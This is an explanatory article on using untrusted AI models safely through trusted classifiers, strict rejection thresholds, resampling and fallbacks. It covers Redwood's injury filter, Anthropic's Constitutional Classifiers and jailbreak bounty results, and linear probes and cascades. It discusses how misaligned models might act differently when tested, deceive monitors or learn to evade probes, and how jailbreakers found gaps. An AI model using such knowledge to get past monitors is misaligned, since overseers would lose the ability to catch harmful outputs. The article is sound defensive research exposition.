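# Trusted Classifiers and Conservative Fallback Policies for Untrusted AI Models

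## The problem of using a capable model that is not trusted

Trusted classifiers and conservative fallback policies let engineers get useful work from an AI model without assuming that all its outputs are safe, which is useful when the best model for a job is also the one they have least reason to trust. The classifier, often a smaller model, checks each output before anyone acts on it, and the fallback policy replaces any rejected output with something safer.

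A family doctor might ask an AI model how to treat a urinary infection in a patient with failing kidneys and six other prescriptions. A strong model returns a full plan with tests to order, an antibiotic, a dose and a follow-up date. The plan is usually very good, but it occasionally includes a drug that this patient's kidneys cannot clear. A much weaker model advises sending a urine sample to the laboratory and calling a specialist, which is safe but tells the doctor almost nothing new.

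The strong model here is an *untrusted model*, a capable model whose outputs nobody assumes to be safe, though it may be harmless. A *trusted model* is one, usually weaker, that people have a separate reason to think will not cause the harm in question. This trust covers only that harm. For example, the weak model is trusted not to issue dangerous prescriptions because it does not prescribe, but that is no reason to trust it to catch every diagnosis.

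A *policy* is a rule that turns each input into an output or action. The rule can be random, as with a language model, which can give different answers to the same question. A *conservative policy* gives up some usefulness to keep harmful outputs rare. Using only the weak model would be one such policy, but the doctor may do better with the strong model and a check on it. The check requires a *classifier*, a model that scores how likely an input or output is to be harmful, and a *threshold*, the score above which the system rejects an output.

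Suppose the strong model writes 1,000 plans, 10 of them harmful, and the classifier rejects 9 of the harmful plans and 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Its *miss rate* (or false negative rate), the share of harmful outputs that it accepts, is 1 in 10. Its *false alarm rate* (or false positive rate), the share of harmless outputs that it rejects, is also 1 in 10. Of the 892 plans that pass, one is harmful, compared with one in 100 before screening. Lowering the threshold for rejection would reduce misses but increase false alarms.

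After the classifier rejects a plan, the system can sample another from the strong model and score it. Repeating this until the classifier accepts an output is called the *filtered policy*. The system also needs a *fallback* for when it rejects an output, such as refusing, using a weaker model or asking a person. Returning no answer is called *abstention*. The *likelihood ratio* for an output is the probability that one policy produces it divided by the probability that another does. If the strong model writes a certain prescription with probability 0.02 and the trusted model with probability 0.0001, the ratio is 200. *Distillation* means training one model to imitate the outputs or judgements of another model or system, often to get similar behaviour at lower cost.

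Abstention is often unsafe in medicine. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) took 100 real written consultations between doctors and specialists, added 1,000 variants, and had physicians rate 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. The advice of individual AI models carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, compared with 37 percent for doing nothing. More than 80 percent of the models' severe errors were omissions of something the patient needed. All these cases come from doctors who chose to consult a specialist, so abstaining is probably more harmful there than across everyday questions. Still, a designer who counts every refusal as harmless will misjudge any system whose users need an answer.

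### Average quality and rare failure

Language models have saturated the older tests of medical knowledge, as Wu and colleagues note, and still make these errors. This is partly because an exam score is an average. If a safe answer scores 1 and a harmful answer 0, a model that gives one harmful answer in 100,000 scores 0.99999, and no exam of ordinary length will distinguish it from a perfect model. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, therefore measure average performance on the intended task separately from a defined kind of catastrophic failure that the system must avoid in use.

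Good average performance from a model is sometimes enough. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Developers can then let the model make mistakes, collect them and retrain. Christiano aims for the model's total utility to fall short of that of an aligned model, which does what people want, by at most a constant times ρk√T. Here ρ is the most that a single decision can gain or lose, k is the number of decisions made before retraining catches up, and T is the total number of decisions. The shortfall per decision is then at most of the order of ρk/√T, which shrinks as the model is used more.

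Proofs of such bounds require convex loss functions. The loss functions of neural networks are not convex, and Christiano offers only a heuristic argument for them. The size of ρ is a more serious limit. If one decision can kill the patient, or do irreversible damage on a larger scale, then ρk is as large as everything at stake and the bound does not rule out disaster.

Ordinary training improves a model's average answer more readily than it removes rare failures. In reinforcement learning, a common late stage in training language models, the model produces sample answers and a reward model scores them. Each update follows the average of (r(y) − b) ∇log p(y), where p(y) is the probability of answer y, r(y) its reward and b a baseline. Answers that score above the baseline become more likely, and the others less likely. But Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the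 Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that a bad answer loses probability directly only if it appears in the sample. An answer with a probability of one in a million has about a 10 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. It may still lose probability indirectly, because probabilities sum to one and the model generalises from similar answers. As the model improves, however, its remaining bad answers are sampled less often and so receive fewer direct corrections.

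Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this in a small experiment. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to continue a single prompt with at most two tokens (words or pieces of words), which let them calculate the exact total probability of continuations containing a word from a list of bad words. Two standard algorithms reduced that probability quickly at first and then hardly any further. Their own method trains a second model to find low-reward answers, then makes the first model less likely to give them. It kept reducing the probability, to a much lower level. All the methods reached nearly the same average reward, so a developer who watched only that number would have seen little difference. The setting is much simpler than a deployed assistant, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but does not measure how large the effect is in practice.

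Developers can also change what they optimise. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a risk-averse variant that maximises the average reward over the worst fraction of responses, say the worst 1 percent, rather than over all responses. Training must still find those responses. According to Zhao and colleagues, such methods typically need many samples, and penalising the worst outputs more heavily usually reduces average performance somewhat.

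The strongest models of late 2026 still show a gap between capability and consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. On average, they had an 85.8 percent chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly on all four tries. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get all 16 answers right only about 61 percent of the time, so the errors must be concentrated on particular questions. The benchmark includes only questions that some model had already failed, which makes errors look more common than they are in everyday use. Wrong answers to these questions also do no harm, so the result is evidence only about consistency. A system that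 must avoid rare harm needs to be right much more than 97 percent of the time.

### Grounds for trusting a model

If the strong model's average score is no reason to trust it, something else must justify trust in the component that checks it. People usually cite a formal proof, a record of safe behavior, or the component's inability to cause the harm.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a component meets a written specification. Control engineers use it for backup controllers in machines whose physics they can write down. In the doctor's case, a programmer could prove that a small program never lets through a dose above the maximum in a table. The proof would not show that the table is right, that the patient's record is up to date, or that the danger comes from the dose. Many harms can't be defined precisely enough for a proof. In an interview with Filan, *Training for Very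 High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler said that researchers must at some point confront tasks where "you can't write down a formal specification of what you want". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), adds that approaches offering general theoretical guarantees may not be ready when developers need them.

Judging a model by its safety record requires no specification, only someone who can recognise a failure, but it takes many tests to show that failures are rare. If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its testers can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 1,000 inputs of that kind. A service with a million users a day could still see thousands of failures daily. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a failure rate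 of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one tenth of that rate takes about 10 million samples. They also found that failures cluster. On one template for arithmetic problems, about 82 percent of a model's errors involved the fraction 2/7, so a test set that happened to leave out that fraction would have made the model look far safer than it was.

According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a large deployment will bring out failures that a small test missed, even when the test questions perfectly resemble the real ones. Test results are even less informative when the questions differ. A model with its own goals might also behave well during testing and differently in deployment.

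An inability safety case, as Shah and colleagues call it, is a structured argument that a system is safe because tests show that it lacks the capability to cause the harm. A model that cannot plan how to deceive its developers is very unlikely to be carrying out such a plan, which is the main reason the trusted model in these designs is usually the weaker one. The tests do not show that the weak model's judgements are correct. It may mistakenly approve a dangerous prescription because it lacks the relevant knowledge about kidneys. The argument also depends on tests that bring out everything the model can do, since a low score may only reflect a poor test.

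### Three sources of harm

How far any of these grounds will carry a system depends on where the harm comes from. Shah and colleagues group risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, a user deliberately gets the model to do harm that its developer does not want. In a mistake, the model causes harm without knowing that it will. In misalignment, the model knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and the definition of "knowingly" is broad enough to cover an instinctive bias that the model acquired in training and makes no attempt to hide. (They add structural risks, which arise among many people and systems with no single party at fault. A check on one model can do little about those.)

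The same dangerous prescription can arise in three ways. A poisoner may pose as a doctor and ask for it. The strong model may fail to consider the patient's kidneys. Or the model may recognise the danger and recommend the drug anyway because it is pursuing a goal of its own.

A classifier that reads requests may stop a user who wants help poisoning someone, and it will find nothing wrong with an honest doctor's question. A classifier that reads prescriptions can catch one that overlooks the patient's kidney problems if it has learned about the drug. Neither result is much evidence of how well a classifier would check a misaligned model, which may understand the patient better than the classifier does and may choose its outputs with the check in mind. A miss rate measured on honest mistakes does not carry over to that situation. Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering to do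 much to reduce the risk from mistakes, including testing, staged deployment and shields that verify an action is safe before the system takes it. They consider severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning models plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what people ask is also more useful to people who ask for terrible things. Their argument is about future AI agents with general intelligence, and they think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

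### Redwood Research's plan of 2021

In August 2021 Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, started a project that included most of the parts of such a system. Paul Christiano had suggested a project along these lines, and *Redwood Research's current project* (Shlegeris, 2021) described it while the work was under way. The team wanted to stop a fiction-writing language model from ever continuing a story with someone getting injured, without making the stories noticeably worse. Injury stood in for some catastrophic act by a far more powerful system.

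1. **A slow, reliable judgement.** A person reads an output and decides whether it is harmful, or some longer process of deliberation does so. Developers can pay for tens of thousands of such judgements during training, on the estimate of Ziegler and colleagues, but not for hundreds of millions in use.
2. **A cheap, conservative classifier.** The team trains a model to imitate the slow judgement. It may reject many harmless outputs by mistake, provided that it never accepts a harmful one and does not reject so much that quality suffers.
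3. **A filtered policy.** The generator writes continuations until the classifier accepts one. Human judges compare filtered with unfiltered continuations, and should prefer the filtered one about half the time.
4. **A single distilled generator.** Running two models over and over for each answer is expensive, so the team trains one model to write acceptable continuations directly, probably by reinforcement learning with the classifier as the source of reward.

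Progress on the last step is much easier to check because the classifier can check it instead of a person. But a generator whose outputs all pass the classifier can still produce anything the classifier misses.

The project built the filter but did not fine-tune the generator, Ziegler told Filan. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood Research (2022) conceded that the system fell well short of never producing an injury. It also criticized the choice of task, because even a model trying to classify correctly could fail if it did not understand that a passage described an injury. The experiment had therefore largely tested for mistakes, although Redwood was mainly interested in misaligned models that do harm on purpose.

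Shlegeris had seen part of this difficulty a year earlier. The team did not count an injury as a failure if the generator also seemed not to understand that anyone had been hurt. That rule makes sense for a study of deliberate harm, but not for the doctor's patient, who is hurt whether or not the generator understood. Shlegeris also considered the alternative, a classifier that rejects by default whatever it does not understand, and noted that this would require a reliable way to detect when the classifier does not understand something.

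## Building a cheap classifier that errs on the side of rejection

Nobody has a reliable way to make a classifier reject everything it fails to understand, but engineers can get closer by deciding whether to tolerate more misses or more false alarms. As in Redwood's plan, they train a small model on a sample of slow, careful judgements so that it can score any new output for harm from 0 to 1. They then choose the threshold for rejection, which sets the balance between the two kinds of error.

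Suppose the score p is the true probability that an output is harmful. Accepting the output has an expected loss of p × M, where M is the loss from a miss. Rejecting it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F, where F is the loss from a false alarm. Rejecting is therefore better whenever p is above F/(F + M). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 499 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.002, and the system should reject even an output that is 99.7 percent likely to be harmless.

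F is small if the system can offer something nearly as good instead. A story generator can write another sentence with almost no loss, but a doctor who gets no answer about a sick patient may lose a great deal. M is usually harder to estimate, and for a catastrophe it may have no sensible upper limit. Engineers can avoid estimating it by deciding how much usefulness they will give up, then lowering the threshold until they have given up that much.

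### Redwood's injury classifier

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood had to turn "nobody gets injured" into something that a small model could learn. They took three-sentence prompts from a large archive of fan fiction and had a generator write the next sentence. The generator was a model with 2.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that they had fine-tuned on the same stories. An injury counted if it was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut and the new sentence either introduced it or showed it to be worse than the prompt suggested. Illness and death counted too.

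Only about 2.4 percent of ordinary continuations contained an injury, so a random sample would have given the classifier few examples of injury to learn from. The team therefore favoured passages likely to turn violent. One of its hand-written rules matched passages that contained "sliced" and a word for a weapon but no word for food. The first training set had 166,210 snippets, each a prompt plus its continuation, and about 10 percent of them contained an injury.

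More than 100 people labelled snippets "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" according to whether an injury had occurred. The team then pushed the classifier toward rejection by treating "Unsure" as injurious during training, settling tied votes in favour of the more injurious label, and repeating injurious examples up to five times to give them more weight. The classifier was a 304-million-parameter version of DeBERTa, a language model designed for analysing text, and was about one ninth the size of the generator.

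The usual training objective is imperfect for this purpose because it rewards raising an injurious snippet's score from 1 to 2 percent as much as raising it from 50 to 100 percent. With a threshold of 2 percent, only the first change affects what the system does. The team designed other objectives to reflect this, but the resulting classifiers behaved much the same.

Next the team lowered the threshold as far as the quality of the stories allowed. It trained four versions of the classifier on different numbers of deliberately deceptive examples, and their thresholds ranged from 0.0017 to 0.0021. By the formula above, a threshold of 0.002 implies that a miss is about 500 times as bad as a false alarm. The real ratio was probably higher, because a training set with extra injuries tends to produce scores above the true probabilities.

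On about 100,000 new snippets not selected for violence, the final version missed 2 of 2,447 injuries and rejected 24.5 percent of the harmless snippets. The other versions missed 2 or 3 injuries and had false alarm rates of up to 27.8 percent. With only two misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. The test also covered only ordinary continuations, and people who tried to write injuries that the classifier would miss still succeeded.

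The final version missed two snippets, both borderline. In one, a character says another looked unwell when they last met, which could mean injury, illness or drink. The other mentions somebody's past life, which implies that a person once died. Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, the test set's labellers had no "Unsure" option and had to mark borderline cases "Yes" or "No". Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore be snippets that the team wanted the classifier to reject.

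### Measuring the loss of quality

To measure how much this caution reduced quality, the team asked people which of two continuations of the same prompt was better, one from the filtered system and one from the unfiltered generator. The quality score is the share of comparisons that the filtered system wins, with a tie counting as half a win, so a score of 50 percent means no loss of quality.

Collecting new comparisons at every threshold would have been slow, so the team collected one set and reused it. For each prompt, it gathered between 4 and 100 pairs of unfiltered continuations, and people judged each pair. To estimate quality at a given threshold, the team kept only the continuations the classifier would have accepted and counted how often they had won, with a tie counting as half a win. For example, if five continuations of a prompt are accepted, and two won, two lost and one tied,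 the prompt scores 2.5 out of 5, or 50 percent. A prompt with no accepted continuations scores zero.

The team chose the lowest threshold at which it could be confident that quality stayed above 48 percent. It then checked quality directly on 5,000 prompts, and the four versions scored between 49.2 and 49.6 percent, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points. Rejecting a quarter of the harmless continuations barely lowered quality, because most stories can go on in many equally good ways.

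However, the measure is an average over prompts, so it can hide complete failure on a few of them. The final version scored 49.4 percent, but a filter that returned nothing for 1.2 percent of prompts and lost no quality on the rest would score the same. Some prompts did have no acceptable continuation, including one in which creatures turn on a group of soldiers and another in which a character recalls that somebody "died in my arms". A writer would notice the filter most in scenes like these.

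Counting wins also ignores how much better the winning sentence is, so a slightly worse sentence counts the same as one that ruins the story. Inattentive raters pull the score toward 50 percent, which makes the study look like a success. The raters compared only single sentences, all from the same modest generator. Forbidding every injury may make a war novel much worse even if it barely affects the quality of a random sentence.

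Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of their system's reliability to being able to set strict thresholds in this task without much loss of output quality. They leave open whether this is also true of open-ended writing in general. It is probably not true of a medical question with one correct drug, because if the classifier rejects that drug by mistake, sampling again will not produce an equally good alternative.

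### Constitutional Classifiers

Human labelling on this scale is too slow for a company that has to respond to new dangers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, replaced most of it with text generated by language models. They wanted to stop users from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They were especially concerned about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get past a model's safety training on the great majority of questions in a field.

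Their method starts with a *constitution*, a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, it allows explaining high-school chemistry but forbids content on purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The developers translate and rephrase these examples, add simulated attacks, and mix in ordinary requests to reduce false alarms. If a new danger appears, they can edit the list and regenerate the data.

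The developers train two classifiers on this data. The input classifier screens the user's request, and the output classifier screens the answer while the main model is still writing it. After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as the estimate exceeds the threshold. Because a stopped answer cannot be resumed, the developers gradually shift training toward the highest estimate so far, which teaches the classifier to give a high score only when there is strong evidence that the complete answer will be harmful.

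On a sample of prompts from earlier attempts to break the system, a model with only safety training gave a harmful answer about 14 percent of the time. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2 percent, and using both screens reduced it to 0.5 percent.

Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds in much the same way as Redwood. They fixed a limit on false alarms and chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most attacks within it. On ordinary multi-turn conversations, for example, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point. This limit is far stricter than Redwood's 25 percent because a user whose harmless request is rejected by Anthropic's classifier gets a refusal, whereas Redwood's generator replaced a rejected sentence without the reader knowing.

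The first prototype was not designed to limit false refusals, and it refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. In a test with prizes of up to $15,000, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and none of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because it is easier to make a system safe if it can refuse almost half of all requests.

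The test also revealed a fault in the software around the classifiers, which sometimes let through as many as 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A low miss rate is of little use if the system does not act on the classifier's result in time.

A later version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent, but it required 23.7 percent more computation. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. False alarms rose more on chemistry questions, so the increase mostly affected people with a legitimate interest in chemistry.

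Anthropic then invited the public to attack a protected model for a week in February 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days, but four people had by the end, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough, which is help a real criminal would not have. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout. Even so, a classifier that almost never misses in ordinary traffic can fail against people who look for what it misses.

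### Linear probes

A separate classifier repeats a lot of work that the main model has already done. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which carry much of the information the model has extracted from the text. A *linear probe* is a very small classifier that uses these activations directly. It multiplies each one by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The score is σ(w·h + b), where h stands for the activations, w for the weights, b for the constant, and σ for the function that converts the sum into the score.

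Running a probe takes very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open 27-billion-parameter model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Copying the activations out of the model also adds little delay. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) measured a slowdown of 0.067 percent when the model handled eight requests at once, and no detectable slowdown with a single request.

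A probe gives one score per token, and engineers must combine these scores into a decision about the whole text. Averaging them works badly on long texts, because a harmful passage may be only a tiny part of the text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* on prompts of up to about a million tokens. A probe that averaged its scores missed 99 percent of the harmful requests in such prompts. One that relied on the highest scores missed none, but it raised a false alarm on 44 percent of harmless long prompts. Their preferred design averages scores over stretches of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3 percent of the harmful requests and had a false alarm rate of 1.2 percent.

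Training a probe to work during an answer raises another problem, because two conversations may share a harmless opening and only one of them may later turn harmful. If every token is given the label of its whole conversation, the probe learns to score the opening at about one half. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore give the most weight in training to the tokens with the highest scores. The probe then has to give a high score only at some point in a harmful conversation, but it is heavily penalised for a high score anywhere in a harmless one. They also average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot stop an answer.

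Developers need a new probe for each model, because a probe's weights fit only the activations they were trained on. But a probe is fairly robust to small changes in how the same model runs. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that rounding differences between hardware settings did not harm probes that score a prompt.

By late 2026, many probes could run at once with little slowdown. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) describes classifiers that apply a few logical rules to features extracted from the activations. With 1,000 of them running, the service kept 97 to 98 percent of its normal speed. But they averaged only about 80 percent accuracy over 24 tasks, which is far too low for a system that must almost never accept a harmful output. *Undercurrent* (2026), a tool for running probes inside a live service, lets users choose what happens when a probe crashes or takes too long.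 The conservative choice is the "fail-closed" setting, which blocks the answer.

### Cascades

Probes on their own are still less accurate than classifiers built from language models, as *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes. A *cascade* combines the two by running the cheap classifier on everything and the expensive one only on doubtful cases. In its general form it has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

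- if the probe's score is τ₁ or lower, the system accepts;
- if the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, the system runs the expensive classifier and follows its decision;
- if the score is τ₂ or higher, the system rejects.

The average computation needed to check a request is C₁ + f × C₂, where C₁ is the computation used by the first classifier, C₂ is that used by the second, and f is the share of requests that reach the second. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) gives illustrative figures of 0.1 percent of the main model's computation for a probe and 25 percent for a large separate classifier. If the probe runs first and 8 percent of requests reach the large classifier, the two together use an average of 0.1 + 0.08 × 25 = 2.1 percent. Running the large classifier on every request would use 25 percent, about 12 times as much.

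The errors are harder to reduce. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful, and that the probe accepts 2 of them, rejects 38 and passes 60 to the large classifier. If the large classifier catches 57 of those 60, the system misses 5. Even a perfect large classifier would miss the 2 that the probe accepted. A conservative designer should therefore set τ₁ very low, even though this sends more requests to the large classifier. If 20 percent of requests reach it, the overhead is 5.1 percent, which is still about a fifth of the overhead of running it on everything.

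Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which assesses each answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own. The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute, so they added a smaller language model as a first stage, and finally replaced that smaller model with a probe. The probe never rejects an exchange by itself. It sends any exchange it flags to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, and the decision depends on a weighted average of both scores.

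The compute each stage uses and the share of traffic it handles explain most of the last saving. The smaller language model used about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and ran on all traffic, while the second stage ran on about 10 percent. Together they used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second stage on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77 percent of that. The probe uses almost no compute and passes 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, so the total falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier total.

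The table gives the results for each system. A high-risk attack is one that obtained substantial answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative cost of checking | Share of real traffic refused | High-risk attacks found | Test queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
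| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The reduction in computation is beyond doubt. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1 percent to computation when it protects Claude Opus 4, a larger model. The improvement in safety is less certain, because the testers found so few successful attacks. If the final system were as vulnerable as the first, testers would have found about 3.7 successes on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. The prizes, questions and protected models also changed between tests. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system. Experts outside the prize programme did find some for the cascade of two language models, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

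Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a similar cascade to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings shaped the probes that now run on Google's Gemini models. They combined the various error rates into one weighted figure. Their preferred probe had an error of 2.64 percent, compared with 2.04 percent for the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. A cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of its cost, although the margins of error were wide.

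They weight errors the opposite way from Redwood, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, because real attacks are very rare and a popular service cannot keep refusing honest users. The preferred probe raised false alarms on only 0.7 percent of ordinary short requests, but missed 8.6 percent of short attacks and 42 percent of those that an AI model had disguised. This tradeoff may be reasonable when the classifier is one of several protections against misuse, but it would be unacceptable if a single miss could be catastrophic.

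A cascade also relies on the cheap classifier being uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested a cascade whose first stage mostly counts words and short strings of letters. That stage handled 80 percent of familiar traffic on its own, with high accuracy. But when attacks came from sources absent from its training data, it confidently labelled 72 percent of them harmless, so they never reached the stronger classifier. Probes use much richer information than word counts, but a probe's confident mistakes would also never reach the stronger classifier.

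The thresholds depend on examples that developers collected in advance. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes a method that sets a threshold to keep false alarms within a chosen limit with 95 percent confidence. On AgentDojo, a set of tests for AI agents, the method used 100 harmless examples and a limit of 10 percent, but the actual false alarm rate was 18.7 percent. A limit on misses is even harder to guarantee, because harmful examples are rarer and future ones may look different from those collected.

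### Trusting a probe on an untrusted model

A linear probe is a list of weights, so it cannot plan or pursue a goal. By the inability argument, it is therefore about as trustworthy as a component can be. But its input comes from inside the untrusted model and may be misleading or incomplete. How much this matters depends on whether the concern is misuse, mistakes or misalignment.

In misuse, the adversary is the user, who controls the prompt but influences the activations only indirectly. Anthropic argues that this makes probes harder to fool than the model's final output. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues caution that a probe could be less robust than a separate classifier because it is part of the model under attack, and they had not tested theirs against people targeting it. Later tests of Anthropic's full system are encouraging, but they covered a probe and a text classifier working together,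 so they don't show how robust the probe is on its own.

Probes may miss a model's honest mistakes. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes that detect sabotage and deception, notes that such probes can only be as accurate as the model's own belief. If the strong model fails to account for the patient's failing kidneys, its activations may contain no sign that the prescription is dangerous. A separate classifier with the relevant medical knowledge could still catch the error.

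Misalignment is the hardest case to judge. In *Telling FIBS*, probes caught more sabotage than every text-based monitor that saw only the model's actions, and the probes did better on more capable models. This is good evidence that a model's activations can reveal deception that its actions do not. However, probes may fail on a model that believes its harmful behaviour is right. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) found this in a small experiment.

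Developers may also struggle to tell what a probe has learned to detect. If they train a truth probe on cases where the task calls for an honest answer, the true answer is always the expected answer too, so the labels cannot show which of the two the probe is tracking. When the task calls for a lie on a yes-or-no question, the two answers are opposites. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compares two probes that were both perfect on new honest examples, so ordinary testing would not have distinguished them. On the same set of harder trials, one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

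Further training can change what the activations contain. If developers penalise a model whenever a fixed probe flags it, the model may learn to evade the probe without changing its behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) instead retrains the probes throughout training. The models' behaviour improved, and a new probe could still detect the relevant property about as well as before. This suggests that developers can train against probes and still use probes as a check, provided they keep fitting new ones. The result does not show that a model trying to mislead the probes would fail.

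A probe is therefore a weak choice as the only check on a model that might be misaligned. In Anthropic's final system, the probe alone clears about 94.5 percent of traffic, which is sensible against misuse. If the concern is misalignment, the same design would accept most outputs on evidence from the model under suspicion. A designer could reduce this dependence by sending a random share of the cleared outputs to a separate classifier. With the illustrative figures above, checking 1 percent of them would add about 0.25 percent to the computation required. That would catch only a small share of the probe's misses, but it could reveal that the probe had stopped working.

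Developers also need a reason to trust the separate classifier. Anthropic's prototype protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers fine-tuned from the same model. This is not a problem when the danger comes from users. But if the model itself were misaligned, a classifier fine-tuned from it might be misaligned too, and a weaker model with a separate training history would be easier to trust.

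## Sampling outputs until the classifier accepts one

A rejected output leaves the user with nothing, so the system usually lets the untrusted model try again. For each prompt, the filtered policy follows these steps:

1. The untrusted model draws an output.
2. The classifier scores it for harm.
3. If the score is no higher than the threshold, the system returns the output and stops.
4. If the score is higher, the system goes back to step 1, unless it has already made N draws.
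5. After N rejections, the system uses its fallback.

Ziegler and colleagues set N to 100 for their story generator, which returned nothing if the classifier rejected all 100 outputs. Drawing more outputs after one is accepted gains nothing, because another accepted output would be no safer on average. In simulations on programming problems, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that stopping at the first acceptance solved about as many problems as using the whole sampling budget, with 5 to 25 percent less computation.

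### How much risk remains

Let h be the harm rate on a prompt, meaning the share of the untrusted model's outputs to that prompt that are harmful. Let m be the classifier's miss rate and f its false alarm rate. A single draw is harmless and accepted with probability (1 − h)(1 − f), and harmful and accepted with probability hm. The acceptance rate is the sum of the two:

a = (1 − h)(1 − f) + hm

The chance that an accepted output is harmful is therefore hm/a. Without a cap, the system needs 1/a draws on average. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derive the same formulas for a checker that screens right and wrong answers. (Work on such checkers calls an accepted wrong answer a "false positive". It corresponds to a miss here.)

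Before filtering, the odds of harm are h to 1 − h. Filtering multiplies these odds by m/(1 − f) for every prompt. For Redwood's final classifier, with m = 2/2,447 and f = 0.245, this divides the odds by about 924, but some prompts start with very high odds of harm.

| Outputs harmful before filtering | Average draws needed | Accepted outputs that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 2.45% (the average in Redwood's test) | 1.4 | 1 in 37,000 |
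| 50% | 2.6 | 1 in 925 |
| 90% | 13 | about 1% |
| 99% | 120 | 9.7% |
| 99.9% | 636 | 52% |

The filter is least reliable on prompts that usually lead to injuries, where it is needed most. For a fight scene in which 99 percent of continuations hurt someone, the system needs about 120 draws to find a continuation that passes, and about 118 of those draws contain an injury. The classifier misses 1 injury in 1,224, so the chance that it accepts one of those 118 is 118/1,224, or 9.7 percent.

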